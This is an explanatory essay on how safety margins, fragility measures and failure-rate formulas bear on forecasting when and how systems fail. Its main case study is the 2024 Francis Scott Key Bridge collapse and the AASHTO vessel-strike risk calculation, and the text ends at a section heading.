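# Forecasting when and how a system will fail when its safety margin is known

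## What a safety margin tells you and what it leaves open

A safety margin is the distance between the load a system bears now and the load at which it fails. Engineers compute margins for beams, dams and aircraft wings. Similarly, bank supervisors compare a bank's capital with the losses it might suffer, and AI developers estimate how far a model is from a capability they consider dangerous. The margin is often the best-founded number available about a system's safety because it comes from measuring the system itself. Planners usually also want to know when the system will fail and what will cause the failure. To forecast that, they need to know both the margin and which events will strike the system, how hard and how soon.

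### The terms, on a bookshelf

Suppose a shelf on two brackets in a plaster wall holds a load of 25 kilograms of books. Its capacity, the most it can bear before it fails, is 40 kilograms, so its safety margin is 15 kilograms. The failure threshold is the level of load or damage at which a system stops doing its job, so it depends on what someone decides that job is. If the shelf fails only when it hits the floor, the threshold is 40 kilograms. If the owner counts it as a failure when the board sags enough for books to slide off, the threshold might be 32 kilograms, and the margin would fall to 7 even though the shelf and books haven't changed.

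A shock is a sudden event that adds load or removes capacity, such as a visitor putting a heavy box on the shelf or a screw slipping. Most shocks do no harm. The shock that sets off a failure is its trigger. A vulnerability is a lasting weakness that lets a shock cause failure or makes the effects of failure larger, such as screws too short for plaster or a row of glass vases underneath. The form of failure is the trigger and the path the failure takes. For example, a box might tear the brackets out of the wall, or a child hanging from the edge might snap the board.

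An owner who knows that her shelf has a 15-kilogram margin knows how close it is to failing, and that ten more kilograms of books will not bring it down. She cannot tell from the margin when the shelf will fall, because that depends on how fast she buys books and who visits. Nor can she tell what will bring it down, since many things could. People often confuse how close a system is to failing with when it will fail and what will trigger the failure, usually by assuming that a thin margin means failure is imminent or that a wide one guarantees safety.

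The margin also applies only to the kind of load that someone measured. A shelf that can hold another fifteen kilograms of books may still fall if a pipe leaks into the plaster. A bridge with ample margin for traffic can have almost none for a ship's impact, and Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge collapsed in 2024 when a ship hit it.

### Five measures of fragility

In *A Framework for Fragility*, the economists Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues (2025) define fragility as the ease with which an object fails, and sort the ways of measuring it into five types. In their model, a stress *s*, meaning a load, acts on an object with characteristics *x* under outside conditions *z* and produces damage *d* = *f*(*s*, *x*, *z*). The object fails when damage reaches a set level *d*\*.

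Critical stress is the smallest load that causes failure, *s*\* = *f*⁻¹(*d*\*). A materials laboratory finds it by increasing the force on a specimen until it breaks. The safety margin is the critical stress minus the present load. To check the damage condition, a tester instead fixes a load and sees whether the object fails under it. Engineers do this when they park heavy trucks at the critical points of a bridge, and bank supervisors do it when they estimate how a hypothetical recession would affect a bank's accounts.

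The same load often does different amounts of damage, but both measures assume that it always does the same amount. Ceramic specimens that look identical break at different loads because of hidden air bubbles. Margalef and colleagues call this internal uncertainty, and it leads to a third measure, the conditional probability of failure at a given load, Pr(failure | *s*). Earthquake engineers plot this probability against the strength of the shaking and call the result a fragility curve.

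External uncertainty is not knowing which load will occur. The fourth measure, the unconditional probability of failure, takes it in by weighting each conditional probability by the chance of that load:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(failure | *s*) × Pr(*s*)

The economists illustrate the difference with invented figures for two countries. In Japan, a building collapses in 30% of earthquakes, and the chance of an earthquake is 20%. In Spain, the building collapses in 60% of earthquakes, but the chance of an earthquake is 5%. The Spanish building is twice as likely to collapse in an earthquake, but its overall chance of collapse is 3%, half the Japanese building's 6%.

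The last measure is a composite index, which averages indicators that its designers believe are associated with failure. For example, the World Bank classifies a country as fragile if it scores below 3.0 on a weighted average of policy and institutional ratings. Building such an index takes little knowledge of how failure happens, and nobody can say what a gap of two points means in practice.

Set against the questions of closeness, timing and trigger, the five come out like this:

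| Measure | How close? | When? | What will set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical stress | Yes, in units of load | No | No |
| Damage condition | Yes or no, at the load tested | No | No |
| Conditional probability | As a chance, at each load | No | No |
| Unconditional probability | Only mixed with how often loads occur | As a chance within a stated period | Only if the analyst builds it up load by load |
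| Composite index | A rough ranking | No | No |

Only the unconditional probability of failure measures more than how close the system is to failing, and it does so under certain conditions. The formula contains no date, so the result is a forecast only if the analyst states the period that Pr(*s*) covers. If Pr(*s*) is the chance of a load within a year, the result is the chance of failure within a year.

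Combining a known safety margin with a list of possible loads and their probabilities can also yield a forecast of the trigger. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that someone puts a heavy box on a shelf, and the shelf fails in eight out of ten such cases. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a child hangs from it, in which case it always fails. Ignoring the small chance of both, the box contributes 8 percentage points and the child 2, so the shelf has a 10% chance of falling, and if it falls, there is an 80% chance that the box caused it. This forecast leaves out any cause that isn't on the list, such as a slipping screw. An analyst can avoid lists by counting past failures, as when someone estimates a country's chance of war from the share of years it has spent at war. But that method assumes future loads will be the same as past ones, and it doesn't identify the likely trigger.

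What a safety margin tells you depends on how failure is defined, so Margalef and colleagues insist on defining it first. They imagine a mayor worried about wildfire. If failure means a fire that burns at least a hectare inside the city limits, the main load is drought, and the mayor clears vegetation and buries power lines. If failure means the loss of at least one home, the relevant load is the intensity of the fire front, and fireproof building materials can widen the margin.

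### Triggers and vulnerabilities

In September 2010, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2007–09, explained to the commission investigating the crisis how small initial shocks had led to so much damage. Bernanke (2010) distinguished the triggers, the events that set off the crisis, from the vulnerabilities, the structural weaknesses in the financial system and its regulation that spread and amplified the first shocks. The most prominent trigger was the prospect of losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. More than $1 trillion of these loans was outstanding, but he pointed out that world stock markets fairly often gain or lose as much in a day as all the subprime losses up to then.

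His account of the summer of 2007 shows the mechanism. On 30 July IKB, a medium-sized German bank, announced that it needed extraordinary support from its state-owned parent and other German banks. A vehicle that IKB kept off its balance sheet had been financing a large portfolio of securities with short-term debt, and lenders had stopped renewing the debt. None of the securities was in default, and only some were linked to subprime mortgages. Such vehicles were vulnerable because they relied on lenders who could withdraw at once. In August alone the US market for this kind of debt shrank by almost $200 billion, as lenders withdrew even from vehicles that probably held no subprime mortgages.

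In *Monitoring the Financial System*, Bernanke (2013) conceded that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the financial crisis. He argued that because shocks are inevitable, supervisors should look for the weaknesses that magnify them: heavy borrowing, long-term assets that depend on short-term funding, tight interconnection, and complexity. Requiring banks to hold more capital and more liquid assets helps against a range of shocks. He said that the Federal Reserve still watches for potential triggers too, such as asset bubbles.

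There is some reason to be cautious about Bernanke's argument. The Federal Reserve, which he led, had missed the crisis, and a theory that nobody can foresee triggers helps excuse that failure. He also listed the vulnerabilities only after the crisis, and in his 2010 testimony he says that the dangers of lending outside the regulated banks were clear "with hindsight". The crisis is good evidence that weaknesses in the system determined how much damage the shock did, but much weaker evidence that supervisors can find those weaknesses in time. Bank failure data provide better evidence on that question.

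Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, goes further in the prologue to his book *Antifragile* (reproduced on the website Farnam Street), arguing that it is far easier to work out whether something is fragile than to predict the event that may harm it. He adds that people can measure fragility but cannot measure risk outside casinos.

*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives the mathematics, starting with a coffee cup that survives any number of small knocks but breaks at one large one. The harm must therefore grow faster than the size of the knock. If Π(*z*) is the effect of a shock of size *z*, with harm counted as negative, then Π(*nz*) < *n*Π(*z*) up to the breaking point, so one shock of size *nz* does more damage than *n* shocks of size *z*. Taleb and Douady note that if harm were proportional to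 the size of the shock, a person would die within hours from the accumulated jolts of touching things and pacing the living room.

Their formal definition takes a central value Ω and a threshold *K* on the bad side of it. The average shortfall below Ω, written *s*⁻, measures how widely outcomes scatter on the bad side. The part of that shortfall which comes from outcomes worse than *K* is

ξ = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* below *K*,

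where *f* is the probability density of outcomes. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂*s*⁻, the amount by which harm beyond the threshold grows when the world becomes slightly more variable.

In practice the analyst doesn't need to know *f*, only to vary the assumed shock up and down by equal amounts and check whether the larger shock adds more harm than the smaller one removes. Taleb and Douady compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which can still show whether the child is growing even though it gives the wrong height.

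A bridge, a nuclear plant or a bank's balance sheet can withstand stress up to a set level but may collapse beyond it, so it is especially sensitive to mistakes about how large shocks can get. An engineer can know the safety margin exactly and still be badly wrong about the chance of failure.

Taleb's claim that detecting fragility is easier than predicting events holds only for the kinds of shock that the tester has thought of. A cup that does well in a test of knocks may crack when someone pours in boiling water. His remark that nobody can measure risk goes too far for shocks with long records, such as earthquakes.

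### The same division in work on global catastrophe

Scholars of human extinction have mostly studied causes, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong goals. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) argues that this is too narrow. It uses a formula from disaster studies, in which risk is hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside source of harm, the vulnerability is a weakness to that harm, and exposure is the contact between the two. As the paper puts it, "A hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." An earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions in an earthquake zone cannot withstand it.

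Studying a system's weaknesses may not show what will trigger a failure, but it narrows down how the failure could unfold. Among the weaknesses Liu and colleagues list are centralised electricity grids, worldwide dependence on a few staple crops, and nuclear forces that stand ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors. A planner who knows about the grid may not know what will knock it out but can still work out which hospitals will lose power. Liu and colleagues allow an exception for hazards so overwhelming that no repair of weaknesses would help, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable. The only protection against such hazards is to prevent the event.

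Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, attribute crises that entangle several global systems to slow stresses, which build over years and decades, and fast triggers, which act within days or months. They use "stress" more narrowly than in the economists' framework, to mean a slow process, such as rising debt or a warming climate, that reduces the safety margin. They picture the system as a ball in a bowl. The stresses make the bowl shallower until a knock that would once have left the ball inside sends it over the rim. A crisis requires both stresses and a trigger. The stresses are somewhat predictable, but the triggers are mostly random and local.

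In a companion guide, *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) warn against "trigger fixation". During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires, which have always started fires, and would not discuss why the fires had become so destructive. Lawrence and colleagues argue that as long as the stresses worsen, one trigger or another will almost inevitably come along, but they admit that no stress analysis so far has predicted precisely when and where a system will tip. Such an analysis can justify thinning a forest, but it can't help officials decide which week to evacuate a town.

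### When the trigger is also the weakness

Bernanke names losses on subprime loans as the leading trigger, and he lists the decline in lending standards that produced so many bad loans among the vulnerabilities. He adds in a footnote that the losses would have been much smaller if weaknesses in the financial system had not done such harm to the economy and to house prices, so the vulnerabilities partly determined the size of the trigger. Greenspan (2010), his predecessor at the Federal Reserve, had told the same commission that the "immediate trigger" was the worldwide spread of securities built on subprime mortgages. That spread took years, and Lawrence and colleagues would presumably call it a slow stress. Their own awkward case is the straw that breaks the camel's back, where the trigger is only the last increment of the pressure that was already building.

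"Trigger" and "vulnerability" are best understood as roles, and one thing can play both. An event is a trigger to the extent that another event could have set off the same failure, and a condition is a vulnerability to the extent that the failure needed it. Analysts can test for this by comparing cases. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) compares the fall in house prices with the collapse of dot-com shares a few years earlier. The fall in house prices wiped out nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, though much of that loss came after September 2008 and so was more a result of the crisis than a cause. The dot-com collapse destroyed more than $8 trillion, but it was followed by a short, mild recession with no major financial instability. Bernanke's explanation is that the dot-com losses fell on many kinds of investor, while the mortgage losses fell on heavily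 indebted banks, brokers and securitisation vehicles.

The 2010 testimony also gives the converse case, in which a different shock hit the same weakness. Lending to risky corporate borrowers suddenly stopped in June 2007, and this too frightened the short-term lenders the system relied on, although the likely losses were again too small to threaten the system by themselves. By this test, the mortgage losses of 2007 were a trigger, since other losses could have started the run. The lax lending standards, which Bernanke also found in commercial property, were a vulnerability. The comparison of two market crashes supports his distinction only weakly, because the crashes differed in many other ways.

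When a load rises gradually to the threshold, as with the straw that broke the camel's back, there is no separate trigger to forecast. The timing is then much easier to estimate, because the forecaster can divide the margin by the rate at which it is shrinking. A shelf that can hold another 15 kilograms and gains three kilograms of books a year has about five years left, provided nobody puts anything else on it.

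## Measuring the margin and turning it into a yearly chance of failure

A safety margin is the load a structure can carry minus the load it will face. An engineer rarely knows either number exactly, because beams from the same mill differ in strength and nobody knows how heavy next winter's worst snowfall will be. A measured margin is therefore an average with a spread around it, and the chance of failure depends on both.

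### From the factor of safety to a probability

Engineers have traditionally expressed the margin as a factor of safety, which is the capacity divided by the load. For the shelf it is 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6. The factor is easy to calculate and write into a building code, but two structures with the same factor can have very different chances of failure.

Suppose an engineer must choose between two designs for a roof. Both have an average capacity of 150 tonnes and face an average load of 100 tonnes, so both have a factor of safety of 1.5. In the consistent design, capacity and load each have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 tonnes. In the variable design, the standard deviation is 22.5 tonnes for capacity and 25 tonnes for load.

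Write *R* for the capacity, which engineers also call resistance, and *S* for the load. The margin is *M* = *R* − *S*, and the roof fails when *M* falls below zero. If capacity and load vary independently, the margin has a standard deviation of √(σ_R² + σ_S²), where σ_R and σ_S are the two standard deviations. The reliability index β is the average margin divided by that number:

β = (average *R* − average *S*) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

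The average margin is 50 tonnes in both designs. For the consistent design, the margin's standard deviation is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 tonnes, so the average margin is about 3.5 standard deviations above failure (β ≈ 3.5). For the variable design, the standard deviation is √(22.5² + 25²) ≈ 33.6 tonnes, so β is about 1.5.

If capacity and load both follow a bell curve, so does the margin, and the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a standard bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. That gives about 0.0002 (one in 5,000) for the consistent design and 0.07 (one in 15) for the variable one. The variable design is more than 300 times as likely to fail, even though both have the same factor of safety.

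These are yearly chances only if *S* is the heaviest load in a year. If *S* is the heaviest load in the roof's fifty-year life, Φ(−β) is the chance of failure over the whole fifty years. Comparing a β with a yearly limit therefore requires knowing which period the β covers.

The formula also needs a correction when capacity tends to fall as load rises, for example when a storm that piles snow on a roof also soaks and weakens its timber. With a correlation of −0.5 between capacity and load, the consistent design's β drops to 2.9 and its chance of failure rises nearly tenfold, to about 0.002.

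### Fragility curves

The reliability index mixes what engineers don't know about the structure with what they don't know about the load. A fragility curve keeps the two apart, because it depends only on the structure. The roof designs have these curves:

| Load (tonnes) | Chance that the consistent design fails | Chance that the variable design fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than 1 in a million | 1.3% |
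| 130 | 2% | 19% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 81% |

The steeper the curve, the better the engineer knows the capacity. If she knew it exactly, the curve would be a vertical step, with no chance of failure below 150 tonnes and certain failure above. To turn the curve back into a single probability, she multiplies the chance of failure at each load by the chance of that load and adds the results, as Margalef and colleagues do.

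Earthquake engineers build fragility curves from surveys of damaged buildings, from computer simulations and, when they have neither, from expert judgement. They usually describe a curve by the strength of shaking at which half the buildings of a type collapse and the spread around that value. Surveys provide plenty of evidence about moderate shaking but very little about the rare shaking that destroys well-built structures, so the part of the curve that matters most for a strong building usually comes from a model.

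### Adding time

For a system that faces separate shocks, the simplest way to bring in time is

failure rate = shocks per year × probability that a shock exceeds the margin.

Suppose a system suffers two shocks a year on average, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The probability that a shock is larger than *x* is then *e*^(−*x*), which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit increase in *x*. With a margin of 6, the failure rate is 2 × *e*^(−6) ≈ 0.005 a year, and the average wait for a failure is one divided by that rate, or about 200 years. Reducing the margin by a sixth, to 5, raises the rate to 2 × *e*^(−5) ≈ 0.0135 a year and shortens the average wait by almost two-thirds, to about 74 years.

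If λ is the yearly failure rate, the chance of at least one failure within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). At a margin of 6, that chance is 0.5% in one year and 39% in a century. This formula holds only if shocks arrive independently at a steady average rate and the system recovers fully after each one. If each shock does lasting damage, the margin shrinks and the failure rate rises.

Uncertainty about the margin also raises the chance of failure. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be 5 or 7, averaging 6. The chance of failure in the coming year is then about 0.76%, compared with 0.49% for a margin known to be exactly 6, because a margin of 5 raises the chance more than a margin of 7 lowers it. Taleb and Douady describe this kind of accelerating harm. A planner who puts her best estimate of the margin into the formula and ignores the estimate's error will therefore tend to underestimate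 the rate.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

The Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977. At about 1:30 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the *Dali*, a container ship about 300 metres long, lost power while leaving the harbour and hit Pier 17, one of the two piers supporting the main span. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died.

American engineers already had a way to estimate the chance of such a collapse. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the country's bridge design standards, had published it in 1991, after a ship brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, applied it to the Key Bridge after the collapse. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) gives the formula:

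AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

AF is the annual frequency of collapse. Engineers calculate it for each pier and each class of ship, then add the results. Its formula, like the shock-rate formula, multiplies the number of shocks by the chance that a given shock causes a failure.

N is the number of ships that pass in a year, sorted by type, size and loading. The NTSB counted 3,775 passages between the two main piers in 2023.

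PA is the probability that a passing ship goes off course. *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping* (Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study of ship strikes on American bridges, explains how engineers estimate it. AASHTO prefers accident records from the waterway. Without them, engineers start from a base rate of 0.6 in 10,000 passages and raise it for bends, currents and dense traffic. At the base rate, Baltimore's 3,775 passages a year would produce about 0.23 off-course ships a year, or about one every four and a half years.

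PG, the geometric probability, is the chance that an off-course ship hits a pier. Engineers assume that the points where such ships cross the line of the bridge follow a bell curve centred on the usual route, with a standard deviation equal to the ship's length. PG is the area under the part of the curve where the ship would touch the pier. The Key Bridge's main span was 366 metres, so each main pier stood about 183 metres from the middle. For a ship as long as the *Dali*, that is only 0.6 standard deviations from the peak of the curve.

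PC is the probability that the bridge collapses if a ship hits it, and it works as a fragility curve. AASHTO's formula uses the ratio of the pier's sideways strength, *H*, to the force of the impact, *P*. If *H* is at least as large as *P*, PC is zero. For ratios between 0.1 and 1, PC is (1 − *H*/*P*)/9, so a bridge whose pier has a quarter of the strength needed to resist the impact has only an 8% chance of collapse. Below 0.1, PC rises steeply towards 1. The middle values are low because the formula is based on damage from collisions between ships, many of which are glancing blows.

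PF reduces the result for anything that shields the pier. The Key Bridge had four dolphins, round structures in the water, each 28 feet across, meant to stop or deflect ships, but the *Dali* missed all four. To calculate PF, engineers work out the range of angles from which a ship would hit the dolphin before the pier, and assume that approach angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. A dolphin that covers every approach between 0 and 30 degrees on one side gives 34% protection, so PF is 0.66.

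Jimenez and colleagues estimate that a large ship would have hit the Key Bridge about once in 33 years. If one ship goes off course every four and a half years, or about 0.23 a year, then roughly one in seven of those ships would hit a pier. They put the NTSB's figure for the chance of collapse after a strike at about 10%. Multiplying 0.23 by one-seventh and then by 10% gives a rough estimate of 0.003 collapses a year. The two teams counted ships differently, so their figures can be combined only approximately.

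The NTSB's total yearly chance of failure, summed over the piers, is 0.002921. Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the channel, account for 98% of it, with 0.001430 and 0.001442. At 2023 levels of traffic, the average wait for a failure would be about 342 years (1/0.002921), though actual waits would vary widely.

AASHTO's limit for critical or essential bridges, such as the Key Bridge, is a 0.0001 chance of collapse a year, or one collapse in 10,000 years. The NTSB's result is 29 times that limit and nearly three times the limit of 0.001 for ordinary bridges. The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation. AASHTO recommended it for older bridges, but neither AASHTO nor the federal government could require it for a bridge designed before 1991.

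### The loose wire

The calculation did not show what would cause a ship to hit the pier. In tests in April 2024, weeks after the accident, investigators set up the *Dali*'s electrical system as it had been that night, and two days later the power went out. After another blackout they traced the fault to a loose signal wire in the main switchboard, and engineers reproduced the failure by pulling the wire out by hand. In November 2025 the NTSB named the wire as the probable cause.

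The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) explains how the wire led to the ship hitting the pier. Someone had fitted a label band over the collar at the wire's tip, so the wire could not go all the way into its socket. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut the low-voltage power. This stopped the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling-water pump, and the engine shut down automatically. The crew restored power after 58 seconds, but they had been using a pump meant for flushing out fuel pipes to feed two of the generators. That pump didn't restart automatically after a blackout, so the generators ran short of fuel and the power failed again. By then the ship was swinging towards Pier 17, which stood only 200 feet outside the channel.

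Bridge engineers could not have forecast this sequence, but they didn't need to, because the base rate for off-course ships comes from counting how often ships lose control, whatever the cause. It includes blackouts, jammed rudders, sleepy helmsmen and causes that nobody has recorded yet. If the owner had done the calculation in 2023, it would have learned that the bridge was far more likely to collapse than the standard allowed, and which two piers to protect. The NTSB lists the lack of this assessment, and of the protection that could have followed from it, among the factors that contributed to the collapse and the deaths.

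The same calculation would not have predicted well which American bridge would fall next. Jimenez and colleagues rank the Key Bridge fourth for the chance of being hit by a large ship, behind three bridges in Louisiana. They expect a ship to hit the top-ranked bridge, the Huey P. Long Bridge, about once in 17 years.

### What the owners of 68 other bridges found

In March 2025 the NTSB identified 68 other bridges that were built before the standard took effect, stood over routes used by ocean-going ships and had no assessment based on recent traffic. It urged their owners to do the calculation. The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4* reports that, by 25 November 2025, 14 of the bridges were over the limit, 22 were under it and the owners of the other 32 were still calculating. The owners reported these results, and the NTSB did not check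 them.

Nearly two in five of the 36 bridges with results failed the test. That share may change as the rest come in, since the owners who finished early are not a random sample. A bridge that exceeds the limit also isn't necessarily close to collapse. At twice the limit for a critical bridge, the average wait for a collapse would still be 5,000 years.

Estimates since then put two well-known bridges below the limit. The Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* gives its Michigan bridge a yearly chance of collapse of 0.000097, or 0.000045 if ships pass one way at a time. A San Francisco Chronicle story, *Major report on Golden Gate Bridge safety makes one thing very clear* (2026), gives the Golden Gate Bridge a yearly chance of between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 70,000.

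| Bridge | Collapses per year | Average wait in years | Share of the 0.0001 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Bridge | 0.002921 | 342 | 29 times |
| Mackinac, two-way ship traffic | 0.000097 | about 10,300 | 97% |
| Mackinac, one-way ship traffic | 0.000045 | about 22,000 | 45% |
| Golden Gate | 0.000014 to 0.000025 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 14% to 25% |

Engineers quoted by the Mackinac Bridge Authority describe both of its results as "comfortably" within the limit. That is fair for one-way traffic, but the two-way result of 0.000097 is better described as "about at the limit". The annual frequency rises in proportion to the number of ships, so 4% more traffic would put the bridge over. The choice of method can matter more than that. When Jimenez and colleagues counted every pier of the Key Bridge, and not only the four nearest the channel, their estimate of the chance of a strike rose by 15%.

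The Golden Gate Bridge is less likely than the Key Bridge to be struck by a ship, and much less likely to collapse if struck. Jimenez and colleagues estimate that a strike would happen about once in 300 years, a ninth as often as at the Key Bridge. A concrete shell up to 28 feet thick surrounds the south tower, and the water around the north tower is so shallow that a fully loaded ship would probably run aground before reaching it. Combining the two studies suggests that fewer than one strike in a hundred would destroy the bridge, compared with about one in ten for the Key Bridge.

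A strong enough bridge can be unlikely to collapse even if it is struck often. The Hale Boggs Bridge in Louisiana has the second-highest chance of a strike in the country, about once in 26 years, yet its owner reports a collapse frequency under the limit. That is possible only if the bridge would survive almost every strike.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Inspectors visited the Key Bridge in March 2021 and May 2023. They rated its deck, the structure above the piers and the piers themselves as satisfactory, and found the pier protection in place and working. They were probably right, but they were looking for corrosion, cracks and other changes since the last visit, and a pier in perfect condition can still be far too weak to stop a ship. The NTSB found that the container ship *Dali* hit Pier 17 with more than four times the force the pier could withstand.

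The same gap exists at the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, which the Maryland Transportation Authority also owns. CBS News reported the authority's statement that the bridge had passed its annual inspections for more than 30 years, but the authority also calculated that the bridge does not meet AASHTO's limit for ship strikes. American law has encouraged this gap because it lets the federal government require owners to assess how much traffic an existing bridge can carry, but not whether it could survive a ship strike. The remedy is to list the loads that could make a structure collapse and check which of them anyone has measured.

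A margin that was adequate when a structure opened can also disappear as loads grow. In 1980 the *Blue Nagoya*, a container ship with about a tenth of the *Dali*'s weight, lost its steering and hit the same pier. It destroyed the fender but did only minor damage to the columns, and the owner rebuilt the fender to the original design. The collision tested the bridge only against a ship of 1980's size. Ships kept growing, and the expansion of the Panama Canal in 2016 brought still larger ones to Baltimore. In September 2026 CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* reported that a Coast Guard inquiry had found ports across the country still vulnerable to a similar disaster.

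With a margin of 6 and shocks of average size 1, the shock-rate formula gave an average wait of 200 years. If the average shock grows by 20%, the wait falls to 74 years, the same as if the system had lost a sixth of its margin. Inspecting the structure would not reveal the difference, because the structure itself has not changed. An owner therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever the traffic changes.

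Estimates of the chance of very large shocks are another weak point, because people usually guess it from the frequency of smaller ones. Suppose an analyst has ten years of records for the system that suffers two shocks a year, or about 20 shocks. She assumes an exponential distribution for their sizes. A colleague fits a heavier-tailed distribution, with the same average but more very large shocks, in which the probability of a shock larger than *x* is (1 + *x*/2)^(−3).

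| Size of shock | Share of shocks that are larger, exponential | Share of shocks that are larger, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1.6% |

A record of 20 shocks could not show which curve is right, because the two are very close up to a size of 3 and each analyst would expect only about one larger shock. At a margin of 6, however, the heavier tail implies a failure every 32 years on average, and the exponential one every 200 years. Only a longer record, or knowledge of what limits the size of a shock, can settle which is right. For ships, one such limit is the depth of the channel they use.

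The reliability index also depends on a guess about tails. Nobody has observed the one failure in 5,000 roofs. Engineers infer that rate from a bell curve whose shape they have checked only near the middle. If the standard deviations in the consistent design were 12 tonnes instead of 10, the chance of failure would be 0.0016, eight times as high, and it takes a lot of test data to tell 10 from 12.

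Finally, a calculation from *R* and *S* covers ordinary variation in materials and loads, but not mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point in the design or half the bolts left out during construction. Suppose the consistent roof design has a calculated chance of failure of 0.0002, and one roof in a thousand contains a mistake bad enough to make it fail in its first year. The overall chance of failure in that year is then about 0.0012, six times the calculated figure, mostly because of mistakes. Thicker beams would hardly change that number, but having a second engineer check the drawings might.

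The *Dali*'s blackout involved several human choices, including the misplaced label, the improvised fuel pump and a breaker setting that meant the crew had to restore power by hand, which took 58 seconds instead of the 10 that the automatic mode would have taken. An analyst predicting blackouts from the failure rates of wires and pumps would probably have left out all of these. AASHTO's base rate includes such errors because accident records include ships that lost control through human error. A rate based on accident records therefore has an advantage over one calculated from component failure rates, as long as the records are still relevant. Jimenez and colleagues cite a study of Florida bridges which found that barges now go off course about half as often as AASHTO's figure implies, probably because navigation equipment has improved.

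### Testing a small rate against the record

A very small calculated failure rate is hard to check against what has happened. Suppose a system has a constant yearly chance of failure *p* and has run for *n* years without failing. The probability of that record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would give the record less than a 5% chance, and solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So *n* years without failure show only that the yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*.

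The Key Bridge had stood for 47 years before it collapsed. That record was compatible with any yearly chance of collapse up to about 6%, more than 600 times AASHTO's limit of 0.0001. To confirm a rate that low, engineers would need about 30,000 bridge-years without a collapse, or about 47,000 if one collapse occurred.

Pooling data from many bridges helps, but not enough. Jimenez and colleagues identify 105 American bridges with enough large ships passing beneath them to pose a possible danger. Together, these bridges would take 286 years to accumulate 30,000 bridge-years, and both ships and bridges would change greatly in that time. Pooling also requires the bridges to be similar, but a strike is about 18 times as likely at the Huey P. Long Bridge as at the Golden Gate.

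It is easier to show that a failure rate is too high than to confirm that it is low. If all 105 bridges just met the yearly limit of 0.0001, about one would fall per century. Jimenez and colleagues cite a count of 17 American bridges brought down by vessels between 1960 and 2011, or one every three years. This suggests that many bridges did not meet the limit, but the comparison is loose because the 17 include bridges hit by barges and bridges outside the 105.

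Jimenez and colleagues also regard that history as consistent with their forecast of one large-ship strike every 2.3 years on the 54 bridges most at risk. This is weak support, because the forecast counts strikes by large ships, most of which would not destroy a bridge, while the history counts collapses caused by vessels of any size. There is also a small error in the 2.3 years, which is one divided by 0.435, the probability of at least one strike in a year. Because a year can bring more than one strike, the rate that gives this probability is 0.57 strikes a year, or one every 1.75 years. The two calculations give practically the same answer for a rate as small as the Key Bridge's, but they differ more for common events.

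The collapse provides some evidence about the NTSB's figure. At a constant rate of 0.002921 a year, the chance of a collapse within 47 years is about 13%. At the limit of 0.0001, it is about 0.5%. The collapse is about 27 times more likely if the NTSB's figure is right than if the bridge had just met the standard. This ratio overstates the evidence, because ships were smaller for most of those years and the NTSB chose to examine this bridge only after it had fallen. With hundreds of bridges in the country, one that met the standard could still have collapsed by chance. But the formula was more than thirty years old and the ship counts came from public tracking data, so the investigators had little room to adjust the answer to fit the event.

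A better test is to break the rate into its factors and check those based on events common enough to count. Satellite and radio tracking records almost every large ship that passes under a bridge, so N is easy to verify. If AASHTO's base rate is right, a port as busy as Baltimore should have an off-course ship every four or five years, and 50 such ports should have about 11 a year in total. A few years of accident reports would show whether the base rate is off by a factor of two. Jimenez and colleagues could not do this nationally because they had no way to get the records from the Coast Guard.

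PC, the chance that a strike brings the bridge down, is the hardest factor to check because large ships rarely hit large piers. Engineers can calculate the strength of a pier and the force of a ship, but the method for converting those two numbers into a probability is still based on damage from old collisions between ships at sea. If the true chance of collapse at Pier 17 was 30% rather than 10%, the Key Bridge's average wait for a collapse was about 114 years rather than 342.

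## Forecasting when failure will come

The precision of a forecast depends mainly on what drives the system to its threshold. When rare shocks cause failures, the time to failure varies widely. The Key Bridge fell after 47 years, although its calculated average time to failure was 342 years. Steady wear produces much less variation, so a forecaster can sometimes predict the year of failure or even the week.

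### Rare shocks

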